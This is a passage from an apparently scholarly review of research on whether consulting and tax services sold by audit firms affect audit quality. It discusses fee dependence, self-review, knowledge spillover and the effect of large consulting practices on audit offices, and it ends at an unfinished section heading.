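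The average combined two opposite results. When clients bought more other services, audits got better ratings among companies registered with the SEC, which include the listed ones, but worse ratings among privately held companies. One possible explanation is that lawsuits and regulators deter auditors of public companies from favouring clients, so the main effect of selling other services is that auditors know the client better. Auditors of private companies run less risk of exposure, so the temptation to favour the client may outweigh that benefit. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the simple model in which auditors gain from leniency when exposure is unlikely.

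One of the study's researchers worked for the audit firm when it collected the data, designed the questionnaire used in the reviews, and obtained the results for research in October 2003. The firm assured him orally that the data were complete and unmodified, but a confidentiality agreement prevents outsiders from checking. The reviewers worked for the firm whose audits they judged, so they could see far more than an outside researcher, but they may have shared their colleagues' view of what was acceptable. The audits are also more than twenty years old and come from a single firm.

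### Companies choose their auditors and what they buy

Studies of these fees face a selection problem because companies choose their auditors and consulting contracts, and the reasons a company buys more from its auditor may also affect its accounts. A fast-growing company needs more advice and has more unpaid customer invoices, so its fees and its unusual accruals can rise together even if its auditor is strict. Selection can also hide harm if well-run companies buy more advice and make fewer accounting errors, because their good accounts will offset any damage that the consulting does to the audit.

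Some companies look for a lenient auditor, a practice known as "opinion-shopping". According to the American Accounting Association, research in its own journal found that most of the distressed American companies studied did this, which reduced their chance of a going-concern warning and increased misstatements in their accounts. If such a company also buys consulting from the auditor it chooses, researchers may blame the consulting for leniency the company had sought from the start. Researchers can adjust for size, debt and growth, but they have no good measure of what managers hoped the auditor would overlook.

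Antle, Gordon, Narayanamoorthy and Zhou addressed part of the problem in 2006 by treating audit fees, fees for other services and unusual accruals as jointly determined. In outline, a model of this kind has three equations:

audit fee = effect of other fees + effect of unusual accruals + company's characteristics

other fees = effect of audit fee + effect of unusual accruals + company's characteristics

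unusual accruals = effect of audit fee + effect of other fees + company's characteristics

An ordinary study estimates only the third equation and takes the fees as given, so it cannot show whether consulting led to the accruals or whether a company with complicated accounts needed more consulting. Estimating the equations together allows for influence in both directions. For British companies, this method linked more spending on other services to smaller unusual accruals, which Quick and colleagues record as an improvement in quality. Ferguson and colleagues had found the reverse in Britain two years earlier. Different samples may explain some of the contrast, but it suggests that estimating the equations together can reverse the result.

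Even with the three equations, researchers who want to estimate the effect of other services need a factor that changes how much a company buys but has no separate effect on its accruals. Such factors are hard to find. For example, a company with many foreign subsidiaries may need more advice, but its accounts are also harder to prepare and audit. If researchers wrongly assume that the subsidiaries affect accruals only through the advice, their estimate of the advice's effect will include the effect of the harder accounts. An event that forced some companies to stop buying other services but didn't affect similar companies would give a cleaner comparison.

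Even if higher fees for other services caused more misstatements, this would not necessarily mean that audits had become worse. In the kind of model that Chan and Liu describe, auditors search harder when they might win consulting work. Mahieux (2022) points out in *Auditors' Incentives and Audit Quality* that fees and misstatements can then rise together while audits become more thorough. This seems unlikely where managers choose the consultants and would prefer an audit that raises few problems.

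### The balance of the evidence on conduct

Quick and colleagues conclude that research has not clearly shown that fees for other services lower the actual quality of audits, and that the most common result is no significant relationship. An earlier review, Velte and Loy's *The Impact of Auditor Rotation, Audit Firm Rotation and Non-Audit Services* (2018), covered 103 studies that used data from 2004 or later. Some were about other services and some were about how long auditors keep a client. Velte and Loy found the results too mixed to give a clear picture.

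Velte and Loy counted how many studies found a significant effect in each direction. This method is crude because a study of 200 companies counts as much as one of 3,000, and a study too small to detect an effect counts as evidence that there is none. Pooling the estimated effects and giving more weight to the precise ones would be better, but it is difficult when one study measures cents of profit and another warnings to bankrupt companies.

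On the other hand, the true relationship could be weaker than the published studies suggest. Quick and colleagues point out that journals are less likely to publish null results, and that some researchers may have tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

Harm seems to appear more often where fewer people are watching the auditor. Besides the private companies Bell and colleagues studied, Quick and colleagues list studies that found worse results at companies with few institutional investors, such as pension funds, and at small clients whose auditor was fairly new. A British study found a stronger effect at family firms. This pattern makes economic sense, but researchers can divide a sample in dozens of ways, and some divisions will produce a significant result by chance. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers had predicted these groups in advance and tested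 the predictions on new data.

Results also differ by country, for reasons nobody has established. Most British studies found lower audit quality where fees for other services were higher, while most studies from the United States, Australia and New Zealand found no significant effect.

Effects may also be easier to find in parts of the accounts that depend heavily on judgement, because an auditor can give way on an estimate without approving anything plainly false. Shipman (2014), in *Do Non-Audit Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined goodwill to try to reconcile the null results with regulators' concerns. Goodwill is the amount that a company paid for another business above the value of its identifiable assets. The company must write it down if the business loses value, and managers often have reason to delay. Carcello and colleagues studied these write-downs in 2020, and Quick and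 colleagues list the result as evidence that audit quality was lower where fees for other services were higher.

Together, these findings are fairly good evidence against a large effect at the typical listed company, but much weaker evidence against a small effect or a large one at a few clients. Quick and colleagues say the findings don't justify restricting other services to protect actual audit quality. That doesn't follow from null results alone, especially since many of them come from a period when the law had already banned the services that worried regulators most.

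### Why null results after a ban prove little

The SEC restricted several services in 2000, and Congress extended the restrictions in 2002. The restrictions covered bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, and taking over a client's internal audit. Since then, American researchers have mostly studied the services that remained legal. Several found harm before the reforms and little or none afterwards. Causholli and colleagues found this pattern for future fees, and Mande and Son (2015) found it for unusual accruals.

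In a hypothetical example, every $1 million of bookkeeping raises the chance of the auditor missing a problem by four percentage points, while another service has no effect. If companies spend equally on the two, a study of total fees will find an increase of two points per $1 million. If the study is repeated after a law bans the bookkeeping, it will find no effect. A researcher with only the later data might wrongly conclude that other services had always been harmless.

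The change doesn't prove that the ban worked either. Sarbanes-Oxley also created the PCAOB, and Andersen's collapse had just shown auditors that a scandal could destroy their firm. Any of these could have made auditors more careful about clients that still bought consulting. Velte and Loy excluded American data from before the reforms because they considered the earlier rules too different.

### What investors believe

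Researchers study independence in appearance by looking at how investors and lenders treat companies that buy a lot of other services from their auditors. One common method uses share prices, which usually rise when a company announces a higher profit than expected but should rise less if investors doubt the figures. Krishnan and colleagues (2005) and Francis and Ke (2006) both found a weaker response at companies with higher fees for other services. Other researchers found that such companies paid more to raise capital, or that more of their shareholders voted against reappointing the auditor.

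Quick and colleagues describe the results of the perception studies as predominantly negative. Of the 34 studies they list, about half found a plainly negative relationship. The others found no relationship, a positive one, or results that varied by service, company or period. The tendency is still much clearer than in the studies of conduct.

The effects on share prices were often small. Frankel and colleagues found that shares of companies with unexpectedly high fees for other services did worse on the day of disclosure, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports that they called this "modest evidence" of investor concern. The effect was not statistically significant over a longer period. Ashbaugh and colleagues found no market reaction. Chaney and Philipich studied Andersen's other clients after the Enron scandal and found that share prices did not fall further at those with high fees for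 other services. A larger fall would be expected if investors had believed that consulting corrupted Andersen.

Companies publish their auditor fees alongside other news, so researchers can't be sure which news moved the share price. Investors may also value a company less because it seems to need a lot of consultants, without doubting its audit. Ghosh and colleagues (2009) came closer to testing fears about independence. They found that investors reacted to other services when the fees were large compared with the auditor's total revenue, but not when they were only a large share of what the client paid the auditor. This is the expected result if investors worry that the auditor depends on the client.

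Surveys measure opinion more directly, and they show that people who know less about accounting and auditing tend to consider other services more harmful. Quick and colleagues see a gap between public belief and the evidence on auditors' conduct that regulators could narrow through education as well as prohibition. But investors are not necessarily mistaken, because they have to consider the small chance of another Enron. A study of average accruals at a few thousand companies would probably not detect a risk that ruins one of them every few years.

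## When other work teaches the auditor, and when the auditor checks its own work

One auditor earns $1 million preparing a client's tax returns, and another earns $1 million keeping a client's books. Both have the same income to lose, but the work may affect their audits differently. While preparing the tax returns, the first auditor may come across a risky transaction that its audit team would have missed. Using information from one service to improve another is called knowledge spillover. The auditor that keeps the books will have to check entries its own staff made, which is called self-review. Most services involve some of each, so a study of total fees can miss both effects.

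### What tax work can teach an auditor

A company's accounts include an estimate of the tax it will eventually pay, even on arrangements that the tax authority may reject. An auditor who does no tax work for the company has to discover these arrangements, then find evidence of how any dispute is likely to end. Tax advisers from the auditor's own firm may already know both. In *Essays on International Auditing*, Sun (2021) reviews 112 papers on tax services sold by auditors and notes that tax advisers work with the client all year, so they can warn the audit team about an unusual transaction months before the accounts are due. They also see how much tax risk the managers take, which helps the audit team because companies that report their tax aggressively tend to do the same in their accounts.

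All of this raises the chance that the auditor finds a problem, but not the chance that it reports one. Sun cites a 2021 study by Lynch and colleagues of "key audit matters", the passages in which auditors tell readers which issues mattered most in the audit. Auditors who stopped listing tax among these matters earned about 17% more in tax fees from the client the following year, while those who started or continued to list it earned about 5% less. This looks more like clients rewarding auditors for leaving tax out than like clients' tax affairs becoming simpler, which would presumably have reduced their need for advice.

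Knowledge spillover can also save money. According to Simunic's *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984), a firm that sells both services can supply them more cheaply than two separate firms could, because it has to learn some things about the client only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs $2 million and that knowledge from consulting cuts this by $300,000. If competition forces the auditor to lower its fee by the same amount, the client gains and the auditor has nothing extra to lose. If the auditor keeps the saving, it earns another $300,000 a year for as long as the client stays, which can give it a reason not to report a problem that the same knowledge helped it find. With a 50% chance of losing the client and five years' profit at stake, as in the earlier examples, an honest adverse report puts another $750,000 at risk.

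Researchers have looked for these savings in audit fees, but fees are a poor test because both higher and lower fees have been taken as evidence of spillover. Simunic found that clients who bought consulting from their auditor paid more for the audit, and thought this consistent with spillover because clients may buy more auditing when it is cheaper to produce. In 2012 Donohoe and Knechel found that clients who bought a lot of tax services from their auditor paid less for the audit, and also attributed this to spillover. The two fees can also rise together without any spillover, because a complicated company needs more auditing and more advice. In 2003 Whisenant and colleagues estimated the two fees jointly for American companies and found no direct effect of one on the other. A low audit fee may also mean that the audit team trusted its tax colleagues and did less checking.

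### Restatements by type of service

*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) avoids the problem of total fees by using a breakdown of fees obtained from the audit firms. It compares 432 yearly accounts that American companies later restated with 512 from similar companies that did not restate. The accounts date from 1995 to 2000, before Congress banned several of the services.

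Kinney and colleagues found that companies that paid their auditor more for tax services restated their financial statements less often. Companies that paid more for "unspecified" services, a leftover category, restated somewhat more often. The study found no significant increase in restatements among companies that paid more for the design of financial information systems or for internal audit (checking, on management's behalf, that the company's procedures work). The significant results came mostly from larger companies.

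The tax result may reflect spillover, but the researchers did not know its cause. In their comment letter to the SEC, *File No. S7-49-02*, they said they had not asked the audit firms to divide tax fees into legal opinions, strategy advice and help with filing. They thought the result held widely enough that restricting tax services would be premature. The same result could also arise if well-run companies were more inclined to buy tax services from their auditor, or if auditors were reluctant to expose their own firm's mistakes.

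The finding about systems design and internal audit makes it harder to argue that Congress was plainly right to ban these services. But if designing a system both teaches the auditor where errors can occur and makes it too trusting, the two effects could offset each other and leave the number of restatements unchanged.

### Later studies of tax services

Knowledge from tax work should help auditors most with tax errors, and Sun reports that Seetharaman and colleagues found this in 2011. They compared 259 companies that had restated their tax figures with 259 similar companies that had not, and found fewer restatements where the auditor sold more tax services. In a comparison of 3,888 pairs, they found no relationship between tax services and restatements in general. The contrast makes it less likely that companies that buy tax services from their auditor are simply better run, since good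 management should reduce other errors too.

Gleason and Mills studied 497 annual accounts of companies whose taxes the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had examined. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had already set aside enough money for their tax disputes, while the others had to add more. An advantage of this measure is that the IRS, rather than the auditor, started the examinations.

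The kind of tax work also seems to matter. Paterson and Valencia found fewer restatements at companies that bought tax services from the same auditor for at least two years in a row, but one-off purchases were associated with more of the most worrying restatements. An auditor probably learns more from preparing a company's return every year than from selling it a single scheme. But a company that suddenly needs tax advice may be going through a takeover or a crisis, which could itself cause the errors.

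Perhaps the best evidence in favour of tax services comes from Robinson's 2008 study of 209 bankrupt American companies, because it measures what auditors told the public. Auditors had warned that 153 of the companies might fail, and they were more likely to have given this warning if they also sold the company tax services. If these services mainly made auditors timid, Robinson should have found the opposite.

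Two other measures are harder to interpret. De Simone and colleagues found that companies buying more tax services from their auditor disclosed fewer weaknesses in the procedures that protect their accounts from error. They concluded that auditors had noticed the weaknesses early enough for the companies to fix them, but Harris and Zhou suggested that auditors were less willing to disclose what they found. The second measure is audit delay, the time between the end of the financial year and the auditor's report. Sun cites two studies that found longer delays where auditors sold tax services and two that found shorter ones, including Knechel and Sharma's *Auditor-Provided Nonaudit Services and Audit Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2012). A New Zealand study found no difference. Even a consistent result would reveal little about audit quality, since an auditor can finish early either because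 it already understands the company or because it has skipped some checks.

### How self-review works

Suppose an audit firm's consultants design a client's sales system, which records a sale when goods leave the warehouse. The consultants assume that customers keep what they receive, but one large customer can return unsold stock under a side agreement, so the system records some sales too early.

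The following year, the audit team asks the consultants what could go wrong so that it can decide where to look. The consultants describe the risks they considered, such as duplicate invoices and wrong shipping dates. The auditors test for these and find very few errors. They don't look for side agreements, because nobody who built the system thought of them. They may also test less than usual because they trust their colleagues.

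If the auditors eventually find the returned stock, reporting it means admitting that their own firm designed a faulty system. The client may demand its money back or sue, and the consultants' careers may suffer. So the auditors have a reason to call the returns an isolated mistake.

Self-review can make an auditor less likely to find a problem and less likely to report it, even though knowing the system helps the auditor find some kinds of error. In another invented example, client systems contain 100 flaws, of which 60 are slips in carrying out the design and 40 come from wrong assumptions. An outside auditor finds half of each kind, 50 in total. The firm that designed the systems finds 48 of the slips but only 4 of the 40 wrong assumptions, 52 in total, which is slightly more than the outsider. But if it reports three-quarters of what it finds and the outsider reports 90%, it reports 39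 flaws and the outsider reports 45.

Fee dependence can't explain all of this. An auditor that had designed the system for free, and expected no more work from the client, would still share the designers' assumptions and dislike admitting mistakes in it, so capping fees for other services would do little to help. A large payment for unrelated advice creates fee dependence but doesn't require the auditor to check its own work.

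Tax advice can create a milder version of the same problem. In the PCAOB's *Open Meeting Statement on Auditor Independence*, a board member warned that when the advice came from the audit team's own firm, the team may not ask whether managers can make tax decisions themselves. Managers may have followed advice they did not understand, and the auditors are poorly placed to notice.

### Attempts to separate self-review from fee dependence

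Few studies separate the two, because the client usually pays for the work that the auditor later checks. Choudhary, Koester and Pawlewicz (2013), in *Tax Non-Audit Services and Client Income Tax Estimation Error*, came close by comparing companies' estimates of their tax with the tax they paid. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor made larger errors. Spillover should have made the errors smaller, especially in this part of the accounts, where tax knowledge ought to help most. Choudhary and colleagues argue that auditors avoid errors serious enough to require a restatement, because they fear lawsuits and reputational damage, but may tolerate smaller ones. That would reconcile their result with the studies of restatements.

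An earlier draft, *Do Auditor-Provided Tax Services Impair Independence or Generate Knowledge Spillover?*, also tested whether fees for other kinds of advice went with worse tax estimates, as they should have if the auditor merely wanted to keep a profitable client. Choudhary and colleagues found no such link, which suggests that the auditor's part in preparing the estimates mattered. In the later version, however, the errors were concentrated where the auditor was checking its own work and also had a financial interest in the client. The study therefore gives some evidence that self-review makes fee dependence worse, but less evidence that self-review does harm on its own. Companies with unusually difficult taxes may also buy more help and make larger errors, although the result held after several adjustments for this.

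Many companies bought less tax work from their auditor after new restrictions on some tax services in 2006, which gave researchers another chance to study how such work affects audits. Lennox compared companies that cut heavily with companies that didn't, using 41,535 yearly accounts from 2002 to 2009. The companies that cut heavily had more restatements both before and after the restrictions, and the gap did not change. Carr and colleagues, however, found that tax estimates improved markedly after such cuts. Both findings can be right if better tax estimates seldom prevent a restatement. Lennox's result is also evidence against a large spillover benefit, because audits should have become worse when auditors lost the knowledge they gained from tax work. But the rules were aimed at aggressive tax schemes, and an auditor may learn less from those than from preparing an ordinary return.

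Kizirian and Sargsyan (2016), in *The Effect Of Non-Audit Services On Independent Auditor Judgment*, read the working papers of 78 audits that one office of a large firm carried out between 1996 and 1999. They recorded how the auditors rated the risk of error in each client's sales figures. The ratings were lower when the auditors' own firm had designed the client's financial system. Other services, such as advice on negotiations, made no significant difference. Kizirian and Sargsyan reason that fee dependence would have lowered the ratings in both cases, and that a better system actually reduces the risk of error.

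The first half of this argument is good evidence against fee dependence, at least in one office. The second half doesn't rule out self-review, because auditors who trusted their colleagues' system too much would have given the same low ratings. A comparison with clients whose new systems came from other firms would have helped.

Joe and Vandervelde (2007) made that kind of comparison in an experiment reported in *Do auditor-provided nonaudit services improve audit effectiveness?* They gave auditors consulting papers that contained signs of trouble at the client. Some auditors did the consulting task themselves, while others only read the papers, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague at the same firm or another audit firm. The auditors identified fewer signs of possible fraud when their own firm had supplied the service than when a different firm had.

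Because the researchers controlled who appeared to have done the work, the auditors' choice of clients can't explain the result. No fees depended on the answers either, though the auditors may have brought habits from jobs where fees did matter. The result could reflect either trust in colleagues or reluctance to criticise them. This single study of a hypothetical client suggests that people from the same firm can be less sceptical of each other's work, but the size of the effect in real audits is unknown.

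### Sorting the services

A service helps the audit most when it teaches the auditor about the company and produces little that the auditor must later check. The sorting below is based mostly on how each service works, because Kinney and colleagues tested only some of the services separately.

| Service | What the auditor may learn | What it then has to judge | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tax returns | Unusual transactions, tax disputes, managers' appetite for risk | Tax figures that draw partly on its own work | Mostly spillover |
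| Designing tax schemes | The same, about fewer transactions | Whether its own scheme would survive a challenge | Mostly self-review |
| Bookkeeping | Almost every transaction | Entries made by its own staff | Mostly self-review |
| Valuation | How managers forecast profits and prices | A figure that it supplied | Mostly self-review |
| Financial systems design | Where errors can enter the accounts | Whether its own safeguards work | Strong effects both ways |
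| Internal audit | Which procedures fail, and how often | Whether its earlier checks were good enough to rely on | Both, with less self-review |

Tax returns are the most favourable case partly because the tax authority may also examine them, so an auditor that conceals a colleague's mistake may be caught. Nobody routinely checks valuations this way, and a small change in expected growth can shift the estimated value by millions of dollars without anyone being able to prove it wrong.

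Bookkeeping is a less obvious case because it teaches the auditor a lot, but the auditor could normally learn most of that by inspecting the books. For internal audit, the balance between what the auditor learns and the risk of checking its own work is closer, because the auditor is checking procedures that the company's own staff designed and run.

Some other services are themselves audits. CalCPA's *The impact of benefit plan audits on the financial statement audit* summarises research on companies that use one firm to audit both their accounts and their employees' benefit plan. These companies had fewer misstatements and shorter audit delays. Spillover would predict this, because the second audit teaches the auditor about the company without requiring it to produce the figures. The researchers also found signs of closer ties between auditor and client, so fee dependence can remain even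 where there is very little self-review.

An audit firm can easily blur the boundaries between services by describing a tax scheme as routine planning, or the design of a system as advice about one. In her *Statement on Proposed Ethics and Independence Rules Concerning Independence, Tax Services*, a member of the PCAOB's board recalled that she had once wanted to ban all non-audit services because she feared such "definitional game-playing". A roundtable on tax services was among the things that later influenced her. Gwilliam and colleagues would put the burden of proof on auditors. They accept that moderate amounts of some services may help, but think regulators should forbid or tightly restrict those whose benefits nobody can clearly demonstrate.

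### Keeping the knowledge without the conflict

Audit firms often propose having one team do the work and another check it. This removes the most direct form of self-review. But both teams belong to the same firm, which would suffer if one exposed the other's mistake. In Joe and Vandervelde's study, auditors were less alert to fraud even when a colleague had done the work.

Separate teams may also lose the knowledge gained from consulting. In the same experiment, only the auditors who had done the consulting task themselves rated the client as riskier. Those who read the consulting papers showed no sign of having learned from them, whether the papers came from their own firm or another one. Taken at face value, this result suggests that separate teams lose the benefit without removing all of the conflict. Using the same people for both jobs keeps the benefit, but they then audit their own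 work. The result also counts against giving the consultants' documents to a different audit firm, which would remove the self-review but might teach the new auditor nothing.

That is probably too pessimistic. People in real firms can talk to each other for months, whereas the participants only had papers to read. Partners at the largest firms told Gleason and Mills that tax partners do tell audit partners about risks in a client's tax accounts. The partners had an interest in saying so, but the lower rate of tax restatements that Seetharaman and colleagues found would be hard to explain if no knowledge passed between the teams. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, which the American accounting profession set up after several audit failures, recommended procedures to make sure that the partner in charge of an audit was told what the firm had learned from other services.

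A handover to a different firm could copy this by including conversations as well as documents. The new auditor could ask the consultants what they had assumed, which problems they had left alone and what had surprised them. The client would have to consent, and the consultants might still hide their mistakes, but the new auditor would have no reason to help hide them. It would hear only about the assumptions the consultants knew they had made, so it would still need to test the system itself.

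Auditors can gain some of this knowledge without selling the client other services. Sun notes that when an audit firm's tax specialists review a client's tax estimate as part of the audit, the review counts as audit work. Goldman and colleagues found in 2021 that audit offices with more experience of complicated tax problems had fewer tax restatements among their clients, mostly among those that bought little tax advice from their auditor. For these clients, general expertise seems to have replaced some of what the auditor would have learned from advising them. The specialists still have to spend time learning about the particular company, which the client pays for through a higher audit fee.

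## How a large consulting business affects the whole audit firm

The largest audit firms now earn most of their consulting income from companies they don't audit, so this income mostly doesn't create fee dependence or self-review. Regulators are still uneasy because consulting has become a bigger business than auditing. According to Accounting Today's *Governance and leadership dynamics in accounting firms needs scrutiny*, the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) earned on average 49% of their 2023 revenue from consulting, 27% from audits and 24% from tax work.

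Three of the Big Four sold or spun off their consulting arms between 2000 and 2002, then rebuilt them, partly by buying other firms. Deloitte, which had kept its consultants, bought KPMG's former consulting practice in 2009 (Lisic, Myers and colleagues, 2019, *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?*).

### How consulting for other companies can affect an audit

A firm's leaders have limited time, money and good staff, and a reason to put them where the firm earns and grows most. Suppose an audit partner spends 300 hours a year on each of five audits, all for clients that have bought no consulting. If the head of the office asks the partner to spend 150 hours of that time helping new consultants win work, each audit loses 30 hours, and the partner becomes less likely to find a problem at any of the five clients.

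Pay and promotion can have a slower effect. If the people who bring in sales become partners, junior auditors will learn to value sales. *Does Big 4 Consulting Impair Audit Quality?* (Lisic, Myers and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft of the same study, collects several such concerns from other researchers, including disputes over pay between auditors and consultants and confusion about whom the firm serves. Auditors who start to see a client's managers as their customers, as consultants do, may become less willing to report a problem, even at a client that will never buy anything but the audit.

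The firm may also prefer to stop auditing a company so that it can sell the company consulting. Cowle, Kleppe and colleagues (2022) studied this effect on the audit market in *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices*. Colorado State University's *Research sees shift in strategy among Big Four accounting consulting firms* reports that they found no loss of audit quality at companies that had probably left the Big Four for such reasons. This finding doesn't show whether audit quality changed at companies that stayed.

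These concerns are about the whole firm or office, so capping what one client may buy from its auditor would do little to address them. The possible benefit to audits also extends beyond the knowledge spillover described in the last section. A consultant who has installed the same software at ten other companies may help audit an eleventh, even without having worked there.

### Offices that absorbed a consulting firm

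Donelson, Ege, Imdieke and Maksymov studied 63 consulting firms that the Big Four bought between 2007 and 2015. The consultants usually moved into the buyer's local audit office, as Maksymov (2020) explains in *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4*. The researchers therefore looked at the buyer's office in the city where each consulting firm had its headquarters. They compared the change in the restatement rate among that office's clients after the purchase with the change over the same period at offices that had no such purchase.

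*Supplemental datasets for the examination of the revival of large consulting practices* (Donelson, Ege and colleagues, 2020) gives detailed results for 18,787 yearly accounts from 2006 to 2016. It separates purchases of consulting firms related to auditing, which specialize in data analytics or in the software that runs a company's operations, from all other purchases. After unrelated purchases, the share of accounts that companies later restated rose by 6.7 percentage points where the consulting firm was large relative to the audit office and by 5.4 points where it was small. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 points for large purchases.

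Most of the increase came from corrections that did not require companies to reissue their old accounts. Serious restatements, which do require this, rose by only about one point, and that estimate was weak. After related purchases, serious restatements fell by 1.7 points when the consulting firm was large, but the fall in all restatements was not statistically significant whether the consulting firm was large or small.

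The harm from unrelated purchases began in the first year, while the benefits of related ones appeared only from the third year. Donelson and colleagues think this is because a commercial culture spreads faster than expertise. The 17 audit partners and directors they interviewed described a more ordinary disruption, in which local leaders asked auditors to help the newcomers win projects. That disruption probably doesn't explain all of the harm, which was larger in the third year than in the first and continued afterwards, when the newcomers should have settled in. But if the newcomers changed the office's culture, a large group should have had a larger effect than a small one, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

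The Big Four also chose where to buy consultancies, and a city full of fast-growing companies might attract consultants and produce more accounting errors whatever the auditors did. The opposite results for related purchases make this explanation less likely, but software consultancies may cluster in different cities. Although the sample contains thousands of accounts, the comparison is based on at most 63 purchases.

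Another possibility is that regulators inspected these offices more closely and so found more errors. Donelson and colleagues searched the PCAOB's inspection reports on the Big Four and found no case where inspectors thought a firm had compromised its independence. This is weak evidence, because the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

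### Offices that sell more to their audit clients

Two other studies also compare offices, but they measure what audit clients paid for other services, so they don't directly test the effect of consulting for companies the firm doesn't audit. Beardsley, Lassila and Omer studied 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. Roddel (2018) reports in *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer* that offices whose clients had pushed down audit fees tended to rely more on other services, and that misstatements became more common when they did. Accounting Today's *Audit firms goof more after lowering fees and providing non-audit services* adds that the decline in quality occurred in large audit firms.

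Low audit fees, rather than distraction from consulting, could explain some of this. An office that earns less from an audit may spend fewer hours on it, and the offices under the most fee pressure may also have been the most eager to sell other services. If so, banning those sales would reduce the office's income and still leave its audits short of hours.

Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, tested whether an office's sales of other services to some clients harm its audits of others. They used 29,502 observations from 2005 to 2015 and found more restatements at offices that emphasised other services, even among clients that bought very little of them. Imdieke says in Roddel (2020), *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows*, that quality falls when other services make up about a quarter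 of the fees an office receives from its audit clients.

The study's main evidence for distraction is the result for clients that bought little consulting, because their auditors had little consulting income from them to protect. But those auditors may have hoped to sell them more, the temptation that Causholli and colleagues studied. An office that sells a lot to its existing clients is probably good at spotting new buyers, so a loss of independence could produce the same pattern. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer could have separated the two explanations by looking at clients that bought little and continued to buy little.

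### Why a study of whole firms found no harm

Lisic and colleagues compared the share of revenue that each of the hundred largest American accounting firms earned from consulting, as reported annually by a trade magazine, with misstatements at the firms' audit clients. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a higher consulting share was associated with more misstatements. After the act, when most of the new consulting customers were companies the firm didn't audit, the researchers found no significant relationship and calculated that any effect they had missed was probably small.

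This result may be consistent with the studies of offices, because an effect on a few offices can easily disappear in a firm-wide average. If a firm has 50 offices of equal size and consulting adds six percentage points to the restatement rate at five of them, the firm's overall rate rises by only 0.6 points. If consultants also improve audits enough to lower the rate by six points at five other offices, the overall rate doesn't change. Lisic and colleagues also acknowledge that the Big Four audited a large part of their sample, which limits the variation they could study. When four firms expand their consulting at the same time, researchers have few ways to separate the effect of consulting from the effects of other changes in those years.

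In a result they call exploratory, Donelson and colleagues found signs of an effect across whole firms. A firm's clients were more likely to need to restate their accounts in years when the firm acquired more staff whose work was unrelated to auditing, and less likely when it acquired more staff whose work was related. This suggests that the kind of consultant matters, and that total consulting revenue is a poor measure of the risk because it combines all kinds.

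The results of Lisic and colleagues' project also depended on the choice of measure. Their 2014 draft, which covered only the Big Four from 2003 to 2011, linked more consulting to more misstatements overall but fewer egregious ones. It also found that auditors with more consulting failed less often to warn of a coming bankruptcy. Investors nevertheless responded less to the profits reported by these auditors' clients, as if they trusted those figures less. In the published version, which covered more firms and years, the link between consulting and investors' response was no longer significant for the period after the act.

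*The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler, 2018) reports an experiment in which planned tests found no difference in audit quality. Unplanned tests suggested that consulting made auditors more cooperative with managers. This fits the worry about culture, but the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Together, the studies give reasonable evidence that absorbing consultants who are no use to auditors can harm a local office's audits, but much weaker evidence that a large consulting business harms audits throughout the firm.

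### The profession's case for mixed firms

Accountants' professional bodies argue that combining audit and consulting in one firm improves audits. The fullest statement of this argument is *Audit quality in a multidisciplinary firm*, which CA ANZ and ACCA published with the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). All three represent accountants or their associations, so they have an interest in the answer.

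Their best argument is that auditors need specialists. They cite a PCAOB sample of audits by large global firms, in which auditors used at least one specialist about 90% of the time. Those audits involved five specialists on average, nearly all employed by the audit firm. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority put experts' share of the audit at 10% to 20% for the 350 largest listed companies.

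These figures show that an auditor needs people who can value a pension scheme or test a computer system, but not that it needs to sell consulting to other companies. CA ANZ and ACCA reply that specialists stay current by working for many kinds of customer, and quote research describing a firm that kept experts only for audit support as "not a viable business model". Their argument is convincing for a geologist whom the auditors need for three weeks a year, but much less so for IT and valuation specialists, who could probably work on audits all year. Specialists in a mixed firm also may not be keen to help the auditors, since Maksymov reports that consultants generally lacked incentives to do so.

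The argument has some independent support. Sherwood, Nagy and Zimmerman (2020), in *Non-CPAs and Office Audit Quality*, measured the share of employees at each American Big Four office who were not certified public accountants. They studied 5,403 yearly accounts from 2009 to 2014. Accounts audited by an office three-quarters of the way up the range were about 32% less likely to contain a material misstatement than those audited by an office a quarter of the way up. If the lower-share office had ten misstatements in every hundred accounts (an invented rate), the higher-share office would have about seven.

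Their measure is crude because it also counts secretaries and junior auditors who haven't qualified. But they found the benefit only at clients with complicated pensions, investments or intangible assets, where specialists should help most. They didn't find it when they sorted clients by how much customers owed them or by their buildings and equipment, which auditors can usually check without a specialist. This makes it more likely that the specialists were responsible, and it fits the benefit that Donelson and colleagues found from related purchases.

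CA ANZ and ACCA go further and claim that most peer-reviewed research finds better audits where a firm offers both audit and other services, citing a single literature overview from 2018. Quick and colleagues' later review doesn't support the claim. Much of this research concerns services sold to audit clients, so it can't settle whether the firm as a whole should have a consulting business.

The financial argument for a large consulting business is that its income helps an audit firm survive when audit fees fall or a lawsuit goes badly. The firm's survival matters to investors as well as partners because so few firms can audit the largest companies. But Andersen's consulting income did not save it, and a firm that can rely on consulting income may charge too little for audits to do them properly.

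The evidence on recruitment is weaker. In an IFAC survey, 80% of young people rated variety and excitement at work as important. But auditors can get variety by auditing different companies, and we can't tell from this result how many young people would turn down a job at an audit-only firm.

### Separating the businesses

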